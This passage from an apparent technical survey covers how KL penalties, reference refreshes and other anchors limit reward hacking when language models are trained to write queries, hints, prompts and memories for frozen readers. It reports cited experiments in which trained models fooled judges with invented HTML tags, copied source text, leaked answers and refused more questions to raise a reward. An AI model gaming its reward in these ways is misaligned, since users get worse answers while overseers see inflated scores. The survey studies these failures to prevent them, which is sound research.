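Another approach is to set a target divergence and adjust β to meet it, as Ma and colleagues did. The share of texts with any given feature can then rise by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.2 allows a rise of up to 32 percentage points. An exploit can still become much more common within that limit, but it can't go from almost never appearing to almost always appearing.

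Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the benefits and costs of a KL penalty on school mathematics problems. One reward came from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. In the other, a small judge model with access to the correct answer scored correctness. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

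| Reward and model size | Untrained | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rules, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model lost nearly all its accuracy. The KL penalty prevented that collapse, as we would expect, because the exploit relied on unusual text. The rule-based reward left much less to exploit, and with that reward the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points.

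Gradient regularisation, Ackermann and colleagues' own method, steers training toward solutions whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. It needs no reference policy and did best in all four rows. The results for the larger model come from single runs. All these models answered the questions themselves, so the method still needs a test with a frozen reader.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also finds that raising β keeps a model closer to its reference policy but reduces exploration. It argues that a KL penalty controls how far the model moves but not in which direction, and proposes suppressing only updates for which the reward is unreliable.

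### When more training makes results worse

Much of the theory comes from training chatbots on a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they trained a language model against an imitation, the gold score rose at first and then fell:

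gold score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

Here a and b are fitted constants, and the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not raise the gold score achievable at a given distance from the starting model. It worked like stopping training early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Ackermann and colleagues found a benefit from the penalty even though they stopped every run early and tuned each method separately. Their 3-billion-parameter chatbot won 52.8% of comparisons with a KL penalty and 44.2% without one.

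*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not especially rare. A model can then behave almost exactly like its reference policy and only occasionally produce a text with a huge, undeserved reward. Its average reward can be as high as we like while its divergence from the reference policy stays close to zero and its usefulness doesn't improve.

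This cannot happen with exact match or F1, because neither can exceed 1. Even with an unbounded reward, the KL penalty for producing strange text can outweigh the reward gained. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that one reward model scored highly, and the best was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the reward by less than 0.03. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

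Other measures of distance may help with particular problems. Kwa and colleagues discuss a proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues to compare how often two models reach each situation, instead of how likely they are to take each action. This could suit a tutor, since small changes in its wording may lead to very different conversations. But Kwa and colleagues show that the weakness with heavy-tailed errors remains.

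**Training does not simply follow the formula.** Li and colleagues tested the effect of sharing one set of weights across many questions by training a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the scoring program accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up an average of 12.8% of the accepted answers. According to the formula, that share should not change.

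The rate of accepted wrong answers fell to 2.5% when each one worked for only one problem. When the same wrong answer worked for all 64, the rate ended at 16.0%, though with large differences between runs. At a higher learning rate, it increased in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so rewarding the wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on others, while rejecting it makes it less likely on all of them.

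An instruction such as "list every plausible answer" works across many questions, so a generator may learn it faster than the formula predicts. The generator could also learn a general habit of stating the answer faster than predicted, even though each answer is different. Both claims are extrapolations from a very small model with no frozen reader.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different problem. Training can make the best texts extremely rare even while the average reward rises, because probability shifts to decent texts first. In one constructed case, the starting model needs at most six samples on average to produce a best text, but basic policy-gradient training still takes exponentially long to learn it. A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow the final improvement is too weak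 to stop the best texts from becoming rare early on. The case is deliberately difficult and has only one question, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### When the exploit is ordinary text

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested KL penalties on exploits that consist of fluent text. The models read a question with several passages and write a long answer. The reward is the share of sentences that a checker model classifies as supported by the passages. A model can raise its reward by copying from the passages, since copied sentences nearly always pass the check.

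The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter model. Empty sentences are the model's own sentences that pass the check but add no information beyond what is in the question. The last column is the share of short reference answers found in the model's text. All values except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Reference answers found |
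|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| No penalty | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| KL penalty and copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the model refused more often and wrote emptier sentences. On two harder test sets, models from the same family refused 44% to 76% of questions, up from less than 8% before training. With an added direct penalty for copying, the model avoided copying mostly by refusing to answer. Pham and colleagues conclude that both penalties only replace one exploit with another.

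The KL penalty prevented the worst damage. With it, the model's answers still contained most of the reference answers they had contained before training. The penalty made a bigger difference for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Without it, the model settled on stock sentences such as "A film was made.", which earned a reward of 99.8%, but its text contained only 0.5% of the reference answers. With the penalty, its text contained 34.5% of them, close to the original 35.1%.

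Pham and colleagues tried only β = 0.04. They argue from the formula that no other value would remove the shortcuts, because at every β the best policy favours whatever raises the reward. The argument is right for exploits that were already as common as copying and refusing. It is less convincing for rare exploits, because a suitable β can make them negligible while leaving room for improvements that are already fairly common. GRPO's version of the penalty also doesn't lead to exactly that policy.

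Their remedy keeps the KL penalty but changes the reward. A sentence earns credit only if it is not copied, adds information beyond the question, and is supported by the passages. Training compares individual sentences rather than whole answers. Across four models and five test sets, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Copying, refusals and empty sentences did not increase.

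These models wrote the final answers themselves, but a generator with a frozen reader could switch exploits in much the same way. The trivial sums that penalised tutors set their students and the copied questions that Wang and colleagues found in query rewriting are similar cases. Both are ordinary text, so a KL penalty does little to prevent them.

**A penalty can also favour short text.** Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to write explanations that match a restaurant's predicted rating (*Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information*). They estimated the match with a separate network that, unlike a frozen reader, was updated during training.

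With that reward alone, one explanation read "Food awesome food amazing amazing delicious delicious". With a KL penalty it became "Amazing food". The penalty removed the repetition, but it also led the generator to write as little as possible, because every additional word adds to the divergence. Adding a reward for varied wording produced "The food is amazing and the service is top notch". A classifier recovered the intended rating from 85.1% of explanations with the original reward alone, 77.8% with the KL penalty added and 81.8% with both additions. A KL penalty could also push a hint generator to leave out useful detail.

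The query, prompt and hint generators in earlier sections used different values of β, but they also differed in their tasks, models and rewards, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Dropping the penalty or moving the anchor

Many recent training recipes leave out the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe for reasoning models, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. DAPO also scores answers with a fixed rule, which is harder to exploit than a reward model. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the term, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

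Recipes without the KL penalty rely on other safeguards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists clipping, dynamic sampling and different ways of normalising rewards. Clipping limits each PPO update but not how far the model can move over many updates, so it does not replace the KL penalty.

DAPO's reasons for dropping the KL penalty apply only partly to a generator trained with a frozen reader. A fixed rule for scoring the reader's answer still leaves the generator's own text unscored, and a model that writes short queries rarely needs to move far from ordinary language.

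A compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the generator. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does this because the KL term otherwise grows until it dominates the loss and progress slows. Huang and colleagues recommend it because a strong penalty can then keep each stage of training close to its reference while the model still moves far from its starting point over many stages.

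Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Last Loop*, shows that if every stage reaches its best policy, refreshing the reference m times has the same effect as a single penalty of β / (m + 1). *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar benefit. For a model trained to match the best of K samples from its starting version, the penalty term falls from β · log K to β · log K / T after T rounds.

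Refreshing the reference also lets exploits grow. At β = 0.1, each stage multiplies the odds of the exploit in the earlier example by about 55. An exploit that starts at one in 10,000 rises to 0.5% after the first stage, 23% after one refresh, 94% after two and 99.9% after three. Each refresh copies the generator's current behaviour, including the exploit, into the reference policy, so the next stage no longer penalises what the generator has already learned.

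Experiments don't follow the formula exactly. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, refreshing the reference raised its win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no smaller fixed β did as well. They attribute this to the long stages between refreshes, during which training settled in regions where the reward model was more accurate. But a different model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained nothing. On a chatbot task with a 3-billion-parameter model, refreshing did worse than a fixed reference, at 49.2% against 52.8%.

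The timing of a refresh also matters. Zhang replaces the anchor only when the model has come close to it, so that the target doesn't move at every step. Verma warns that refreshing about every 100 steps is safe only with an algorithm designed for it. If the anchor is meant to preserve the starting model's abilities, Verma prefers to keep it fixed and either raise β or stop training earlier.

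## What else can a generator be anchored to?

A KL penalty keeps the generator near its own starting point, so it does little about exploits that the starting model already uses. Other anchors hold different things fixed, and each blocks a different exploit:

| Anchor | What it blocks | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's expectations | Statements that make sense only to someone who knows the answer | Doing all the reader's work in small steps |
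| The original question | Replacing the question with a different one | Queries that find misleading documents |
| The retrieved text | Invented claims | Leaving out important evidence |
| Example texts | Malformed or meaningless text | Any faults in the examples |
| A stronger model | Text the stronger model finds implausible | Exploits written in ordinary language |

### The reader's expectations

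Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a generator that knows the answer from the start. Their Reinforcement-Learned Teacher, developed at the company Sakana AI, receives a problem q with its full written solution s, and writes an explanation t that leads from one to the other. A frozen student model acts as the reader during training. Apart from two small terms, the reward is:

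r = average log p_student(s | q, t) − λ · average KL( p_teacher(· | q, s) ‖ p_student(· | q) )

The first average covers the tokens of the solution. It is high when the student assigns the solution a high probability given the explanation. The student doesn't have to solve the problem itself, so even an explanation that wouldn't lead it to the answer gets a graded score.

The second average covers the tokens of the explanation, and λ is 3. At each token, it compares the teacher's prediction with a student's, given the problem and the explanation so far but not the solution. The two predictions differ sharply when the teacher writes something the student had no basis for predicting.

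Suppose the solution is "42". A teacher that opens with "42" makes the student almost certain of the solution, so the first term is close to 0, its maximum. But the teacher gave that token a probability near 1, while a student that is given only the problem might give it 1%. The divergence at that token is log(1 / 0.01), or about 4.6. If the explanation first reaches "6 × 7 =", the student might give "42" a probability of 95%, which reduces the divergence to about 0.05. The first term is equally high for both explanations.

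In a 1,000-token explanation, however, one leaked token adds less than 0.005 to the average divergence. The two small terms give single tokens more weight by adding 1% of the lowest log-probability in the solution to the first average and 1% of the highest divergence in the explanation to the second. With the second term, the leaked token adds a further 0.046, ten times its effect on the average.

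Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher, fine-tuned new students on its explanations of about 17,000 problems, and tested the students on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA). They also removed parts of the reward. Accuracy for 7-billion-parameter students, in per cent, was:

| Source of explanations | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
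|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, edited afterwards | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Teacher, full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Teacher, no divergence term | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| Teacher, averages only | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |

Without the divergence term, the teacher learned to repeat the solution as its explanation, and students trained on its text did worse than students with no such training. On MATH 500, they solved 95 fewer of the 500 problems than students of a teacher trained with the full reward, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

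That run still had an ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.04, although training refreshed the reference policy every 32 steps. The penalty could do little to discourage copying the solution because the reference policy is also given the solution and so assigns copying a high probability. The student's predictions are a better anchor here because the student isn't given the solution.

When the reward used only averages, the teacher's explanations became almost twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's. The teacher added repetitive checks, which made each difficult step count for less in the average.

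The teacher's lead over DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, is less certain because each student answered each AIME problem once, and one problem is worth 3.3 points. But the lead also appeared with only 1,000 explanations (47.4% against 42.4%) and with 32-billion-parameter students (73.2% against 71.5%).

These results show that the explanations are good training material, but not how well a frozen reader would answer when shown them, because the tested students had all learned from them. The method also needs the reader's token probabilities, as does Xia and colleagues' discount for reliance on hints.

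This anchor also would not stop a tutor from doing the student's work. The student already assigns a high probability to "5" after "2 + 3 =", so the anchor barely penalises the tutor for giving away the answer. It penalises answers that do not follow from the preceding text, which suits explanations better than hints.

### The original question

A system can also keep using the original question, whatever the generator writes. In Rewrite-Retrieve-Read and *s3*, the reader always answers the original question, so a rewrite cannot change which question is answered. *s3* also uses the original question for its first search, which raised its score by about four points. Both safeguards are outside the reward, so the generator cannot learn to remove them.

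*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares adding a rewritten query to the original with replacing the original. Its 7-billion-parameter generator rewrites searches on a short-video platform, using the last video the user watched as context. A model that ranks videos supplies the reward, and there is no reader. Normally, the rewrite adds a second relevance score to the one for the original query. When the rewrite's score replaced the original score in the final ranking stage, some measures of user engagement rose, but more unsafe content got through. Results also suffered when the generator had misjudged what the user wanted, because the original query's score was no longer there to correct the mistake.

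Keeping the original query limits the damage from a bad rewrite, but it doesn't stop the generator from exploiting its reward. Wen and colleagues' generator learned to hedge by adding clauses that named several possible intentions, because the ranking model gave slightly higher scores to texts with more matching words. A mild length penalty reduced the average rewrite from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of rewrites cut off at the length limit from 82% to 38%, while relevance scores improved slightly.

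**Rewarding similarity to the question.** Another option is to give the generator credit for staying close to the original wording:

R = A + w · similarity

A is the score for the answer or the search results. Copying the question gives a similarity of 1, so a rewrite with a similarity of 0.7 has to raise A by more than 0.3w to earn more reward than a copy. In Wang and colleagues' copying experiments on HotpotQA, the best training condition improved the search score by only 0.031 over the original questions. At that similarity, a weight w above about 0.10 would have made copying the better choice. One remedy is to cap the similarity reward so that a copy earns no more of it than a reasonably close rewrite.

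*WeFair* (2026) instead measures similarity to a reformulation written by a person. In a separate version of its reward, a judge model can give a bonus only to rewrites that differ from the original query. Wen and colleagues allow copying when the original query scores better than every sampled rewrite by a set margin, in which case training treats the original as the preferred output.

Similar wording doesn't guarantee the same meaning. In *WeFair*, a user wanted to watch videos of people eating crepe cake, and one rewrite was "How to make crepe cake". In *GRAPE* (2025), a rewriter trained on raw similarity scores kept increasing them even as the search ranked the right result first less and less often.

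Systems that send several rewrites at once can limit drift by weighting them. In an example from *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026), the original query is about the ingredients of Supartz injections, but one rewrite is about the ingredients' purpose. The paper's system uses feedback from a ranking model to give such rewrites less weight.

### The retrieved text

A generator that summarises documents for the reader can add a false claim or answer the question itself. Restricting it to selecting sentences from the documents prevents it from inventing anything. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) describes an earlier system, RECOMP, that trained two compressors on the reader's performance, one that selected sentences and one that wrote summaries. They reduced documents to about 6% of their length and could return nothing when the documents didn't help.

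Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2026), in *EffComp*, trained a small sentence selector on the answers of a frozen 9-billion-parameter reader, Gemma 2. An existing ranking model first reduces 30 retrieved documents to ten, and the selector then marks each sentence to keep or discard. If τ is the share of the text that remains, the reward is:

r = α + (1 − α)(1 − τ) if the reader's answer contains the reference

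r = −(1 − α)(1 − τ) otherwise

With α = 0.8, for example, the rewards are:

| Text kept | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.99 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 |

The shortest successful selection earns the highest reward. If every attempt fails, the highest reward goes to the longest selection, so the selector learns to keep more text for that kind of question.

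Tungsununtham and colleagues removed questions that the reader fails even with all the text and questions that it answers without any text. Under the formula, the first group would train the selector to keep everything, and the second would train it to discard everything. About 20,000 of HotpotQA's 90,000 training questions remained.

The reader's accuracy by the containment test, in per cent, was:

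| Text given to the reader | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 documents | 34.6 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 77.4 |
| Ten top-ranked documents | 35.2 | 23.8 | 29.6 | 79.9 |
| Summary written by CompAct | 31.2 | 16.8 | 27.8 | 77.6 |
| Selected sentences | 36.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 79.5 |

The selected sentences made up only 2% to 7% of the original text. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the ranking step lowered the selector's score, which reached 28.9% without it. CompAct, a 7-billion-parameter summariser, was trained differently, so its lower scores don't prove that selecting sentences is better than writing summaries.

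The selector also worked with readers it hadn't trained with. On HotpotQA, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 24.9% to 31.3% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 28.0% to 45.0%, but made little difference to GPT-4o mini (35.8% with all the documents, 35.0% with the selection). Claude's gain probably has more to do with how it handled 30 documents than with this selector, because every other compressor in the test improved Claude's score too.

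Selecting sentences from the source, rather than summarising it, can prevent factual errors that mislead the reader. One HotpotQA example concerns the director of a 1994 superhero film in which Ben Stein appeared. Two summarisers named the wrong film, *The Shadow*, and the reader gave that film's director. The selector kept the sentences about Stein and *The Mask*, and the reader answered correctly.

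Tungsununtham and colleagues also had three commercial models check whether each compressed text followed from the original documents. In this check, 25% of the selections were judged not fully supported, compared with 34% of CompAct's summaries and 53% of those from RECOMP's summariser. Every selected sentence is copied from the documents, so the 25% must reflect either the models' mistakes or sentences that mislead out of context.

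*BRIEF-Pro* (2025) warns of the second problem, for instance when a selection keeps a pronoun but drops the name it refers to. The selection about Ben Stein begins with "He is" and doesn't name him, though the reader could still use it.

Selection doesn't prevent omissions either, and the reader's answer may not reveal them. *SELD* (2026) found that, among compressed texts that left the reader's answer unchanged, those made by deleting individual words almost never kept at least 90% of the annotated evidence. An end-task reward would give these texts full marks. *RECON* (2025) raises the same concern about summaries, since exact match doesn't measure whether a summary is faithful or complete.

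A selector can also leak a guess by keeping only the sentence that names its preferred answer. Rewarding evidence as well as answers discourages this. *Context-Picker* (2025) first removes passages one at a time to find the smallest set that still supports the answer, then trains a selector on these sets. This method improved accuracy on four of five datasets. *Preview-Guided Memory* (2026) rewards coverage of the evidence and deducts points when a selection leads to a wrong answer but the full text would have led to a correct one.

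### Example texts

Ma and colleagues' warm-up anchors the generator to example queries only at the start, and reinforcement learning can then move it away. Tungsununtham and colleagues tested how much a warm-up contributes. Theirs taught the selector to keep sentences containing the answer. They then measured the share of annotated supporting sentences that each version kept on HotpotQA:

| Training | Supporting sentences kept |
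|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 75.8% |
| Later training only | 84.1% |
| Both | 91.1% |

The warm-up alone misses sentences that connect two facts without mentioning the answer. A selector can also raise this figure by keeping more text, so the figure alone doesn't measure selection quality.

The later training alternates between reinforcement learning and supervised training on the best selection found so far for each question. On validation questions, alternating reached high accuracy sooner than reinforcement learning alone but produced longer selections.

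Wen and colleagues put the supervised term directly into the training objective. Their main method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of rewrites and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Only the gap between them counts, so DPO can succeed while both become less probable. In one run, the average log-probability of the better rewrites fell from −20 to −100 over 10,000 steps, even though DPO's formula includes a reference policy. Wen and colleagues then used:

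loss = DPO + 0.1 · BCO − 0.1 · log π(better rewrite | query)

BCO is a term that judges each rewrite separately instead of in pairs. With this loss, the average log-probability rose from −20 to −10. The scores on held-out queries were:

| Training | Reward | Rewrites that beat the original query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 60.3% |
| Supervised only | 1.83 | 63.2% |
| DPO only | 1.89 | 63.9% |
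| Supervised, then DPO | 1.88 | 64.2% |
| Mixed loss | 1.93 | 66.4% |

The mixed loss did best, but it adds two terms at once, so the supervised term may not account for all of the improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that a separate supervised stage narrows the range of rewrites the generator tries later, but a difference of 0.01 in reward is too small to support that.

Both systems use the generator's own high-scoring outputs as examples for supervised training. These examples keep its text stable, but if an exploit scores well, the generator will learn the exploit from them too. Lewis and colleagues avoided this in their negotiation game by using human dialogues as examples.

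### A stronger model

Example texts cover only the situations that occur in them. A larger frozen model can instead give a prediction for every token the generator writes, including after a mistake. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) uses these predictions to anchor a model that answers questions in languages such as Korean and Thai when all the retrieved documents are in English. Models often slip into English or misuse the evidence in this setting.

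The objective is:

R − β · average KL( π_θ ‖ π_large )

R combines a check that the answer is in the right language, its overlap with the reference in three-character sequences, and a judge model's score. The penalty has the same form as a KL penalty to the starting model, but uses the larger model instead. It can therefore pull the smaller model towards better text than the smaller model could write at the start. The larger model doesn't have to generate text, but it must share the smaller one's vocabulary.

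The table gives the average of the three measures, out of 100, on biomedical questions and on HotpotQA:

| Training | Biomedical, Llama 3B | Biomedical, Qwen 4B | HotpotQA, Llama 3B | HotpotQA, Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 73.1 | 82.0 | 72.7 | 74.8 |
| Anchor only | 70.0 | 79.5 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Both | 74.8 | 82.9 | 73.9 | 79.7 |

The combination came first in all four settings. Training on the reward alone sometimes made the model worse at keeping to the right language, by up to 27 percentage points, and the anchor prevented this. Removing the language check from R lowered the overall average by only 0.15 points, so the anchor and the other reward terms were nearly enough to keep the model in the right language.

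The anchor worked best with β between 0.002 and 0.02, while at 0.2 it held the model too close to the larger one. Within that range, the judge's score still fell as β rose. Anchoring to a frozen model the same size as the one in training also helped, though less than anchoring to a larger one, so part of the benefit probably comes from having any fixed anchor. On questions written by people rather than machine-translated, the combined method's advantage over the reward alone shrank to 0.6 points (57.8 against 57.2).

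The trained model in these experiments writes the final answer. When a frozen reader writes the answer instead, a larger model could anchor the wording of a query or hint in the same way. Like the ordinary KL penalty, this anchor would probably discourage strings like "What is name" more than it discourages leaked answers.

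## What happens when the generator writes prompts, memories or tool instructions?

A search query or hint usually serves a single question. A generator can also write an instruction that the reader follows for a whole task, a note that the reader may need weeks later, or advice about which tool to use next. The training works the same way, but the reward may arrive long after the generator writes the text, and it reflects only the situations that come up in training.

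### Keywords and task instructions

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, trained small T5 models to write hints for ChatGPT and other frozen models. For news articles, the hint was a list of keywords for the frozen model to include in its summary. The T5 model was first trained on keywords from reference summaries. It was then trained with PPO, where the reward was the summary's ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the reference, minus a KL penalty.

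The generator also earned 1 point for each keyword that appeared in the reference summary and lost 0.2 for each one that didn't. A keyword with probability p of appearing there earns p − 0.2(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p exceeds 1/6. The bonus therefore encourages long lists of guesses, although the ROUGE term may counteract this if the extra keywords make the summary worse. With the trained hints, ROUGE and two similar scores rose by one to two points.

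In a second experiment, the hint told the reader what each reply in a booking dialogue should convey, such as which hotels are available. The reward was BLEU, another measure of overlap with a reference. With ChatGPT as the reader and only 80 training dialogues, the scores were:

| Hints | Suitable option offered | All requests answered | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 44.1% | 10.5 |
| Warm-up only | 76.6% | 66.5% | 11.2 |
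| Warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.9% | 82.2% | 10.2 |

In all eight comparisons, which covered two readers, two amounts of training data and two versions of the test, reinforcement learning improved the two measures that were not in the reward, while BLEU fell slightly. The BLEU scores in the reward and the test were not identical, because the reward scored single replies and the test scored all replies together. Even so, the hints became more useful for some reason other than closer overlap with the references.

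The generator wrote a separate opening, such as "Let's think step by step", for each arithmetic problem. It beat the best fixed prompt by 2.4 points on one test (six of 250 questions) and 0.4 points on another (one of 254).

*PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah et al., 2024) trained a generator to write a single instruction for a whole task. The generator and the frozen reader were both versions of Google's PaLM 2. On Natural Questions, training changed the instruction from "Answer the question" to a request for a short answer of no more than 15 words, with an example, and exact match rose from 24.1% to 30.2%. The instruction gave the reader no facts about the questions, so much of the gain probably came from answers worded more like the reference answers.

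Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 29.9% to 53.6%, but the original prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". On sentiment classification, where the original prompt already scored 96.3%, the gain was 0.3 points.

Kong and colleagues also compared rewards. All the scores below are exact match on Natural Questions, whatever the training reward was:

| Training reward | Exact match |
|---|---|
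| Exact match | 29.3% |
| F1 | 30.6% |
| Perplexity of the reference answer | 12.7% |
| F1 and perplexity together | 32.3% |

The F1 reward apparently did not lead the generator to ask for several answers at once, since that would have lowered exact match. The perplexity reward gave much worse results than the original prompt. It measures the probability the reader assigns to the reference answer, which a prompt can raise without making the reader give that answer.

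The prompts were ordinary English, unlike RLPrompt's strings of symbols. Kong and colleagues credit the stronger generator and the KL penalty for this, but did not test them separately.

### Advice for closed models

The advisors that Asawa and colleagues trained write new advice for each input and need no warm-up. One task was translating Kalamang, a language with very little written material, into English. The reward was chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences. With GPT-4o mini as the reader, the score rose from 33.1 to 45.8. Asawa and colleagues also used an open model as the reader, which let them compare advice with training the reader directly. Advice produced about 70% of the gain from direct training.

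The advice also helped readers that had no part in the training:

| Task and measure | Reader in training | New reader | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, chrF | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Translation, chrF | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Preferred review length, reward | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Software repair, number of steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
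| Software repair, number of steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

How much advice helps a new model depends on what that model lacks. GPT-5 already translated about as well without advice as GPT-4o mini did with it, so advice could add little. Advice that a particular user likes ten-word reviews transfers easily because no model has that information in advance. A trained advisor made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini on general mathematics problems, where the model already had the knowledge the advisor could provide.

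The advisor may also leak answers in the review task. For a user who wanted ten words about *Frankenstein*, the trained advisor stated the length and then added a finished review of about that length for the reader to copy. Asawa and colleagues present this as an example of a learned preference. Supplying the review does no harm when only the length matters, but the advisor is then writing it for the reader.

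Bad advice can lower a reader's score. On the tax task, GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. About half of the gain from training the advisor therefore only brought GPT-4.1 mini back to its score without advice.

Rewarding the advice itself, instead of the reader's result, takes less compute but is less reliable. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a supervised advisor using GRPO, with a reward based on comparing its advice with a teacher's. The reward could rise on the training questions without the reader's answers improving.

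### Do memory writers store facts in general?

A generator that writes memories reads a long conversation and decides what to keep, and a reader later answers questions from those notes. In Yan, Yang and colleagues' *Memory-R1* (2025), the generator can add, update or delete an entry, or leave the memory unchanged. If a user mentions adopting a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout, the generator should combine the two facts instead of replacing the first.

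The memory writer earns a reward when the reader's answer exactly matches the correct one. The reader is frozen while the memory writer trains, but Yan and colleagues also train the reader separately, so the final scores don't show how much the memories alone helped. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full system trained with GRPO reached an F1 of 45.0 on LoCoMo, a test of long conversations, compared with 30.4 for Mem0, an untrained memory system. A version that imitated GPT-5 instead of using reinforcement learning scored 42.8, which is 2.2 points below GRPO but 1.8 points above PPO.

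Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, kept the reader frozen throughout. A 4-billion-parameter generator reads the text in pieces and writes to the memory after each one. A fixed search program then picks entries for a frozen 32-billion-parameter reader. The reward for each step is:

r = answers + valid calls + β · compression + γ · content

The first reward term is the reader's score on questions about the whole text. The second is the share of memory commands that run without error. The third, compression, is 1 minus the ratio of memory length to source length. The fourth, content, is the share of entries that a judge model accepts as suitable. There is no KL penalty.

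The valid-call term is useful early in training but easy to satisfy. It measures the share of calls that are valid, so one safe command scores as much as ten correct ones, and one error among ten lowers the score by a tenth of a point. Only the answer term rewards storing more.

Training raised the average score on seven validation tasks from 0.389 to 0.642, compared with 0.567 for searching the original text. Removing the content term lowered it to 0.543. The compression term needed a small weight:

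| β | Average score | Average memory length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.630 | 7,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.642 | 7,900 |
| 0.2 | 0.525 | 4,700 |
| 0.4 | 0.509 | 3,600 |

At β = 0.2, the memory for one classification task shrank from 6,500 tokens to 800, and accuracy fell from 65.8% to 17.6%. The shorter memory probably earned less total reward, so this does not look like reward hacking. Compression could add only about 0.2 to the reward, while the answer term fell by 0.48. Shortening a memory is easy to learn and reliably increases the compression term, so training may have converged on short memories before the generator learned what to keep.

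**What happens to a fact that no question tests?** Storing it cannot change the answer term, and a compression term slightly lowers the reward for storing it. Suppose a fact takes 20 tokens in a 10,000-token conversation, and the reward uses 100 questions. At β = 0.05, storing the fact lowers the reward by 0.0001, while one more correct answer adds 0.01. Storing the fact therefore raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 1% chance of making one more answer correct. At β = 0.4, that threshold rises to 8%.

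The writer does not see the questions beforehand, so it has to learn which kinds of facts they are usually about. If training questions are often about pets and never about medicines, the best policy under this reward is to leave out facts about medicines.

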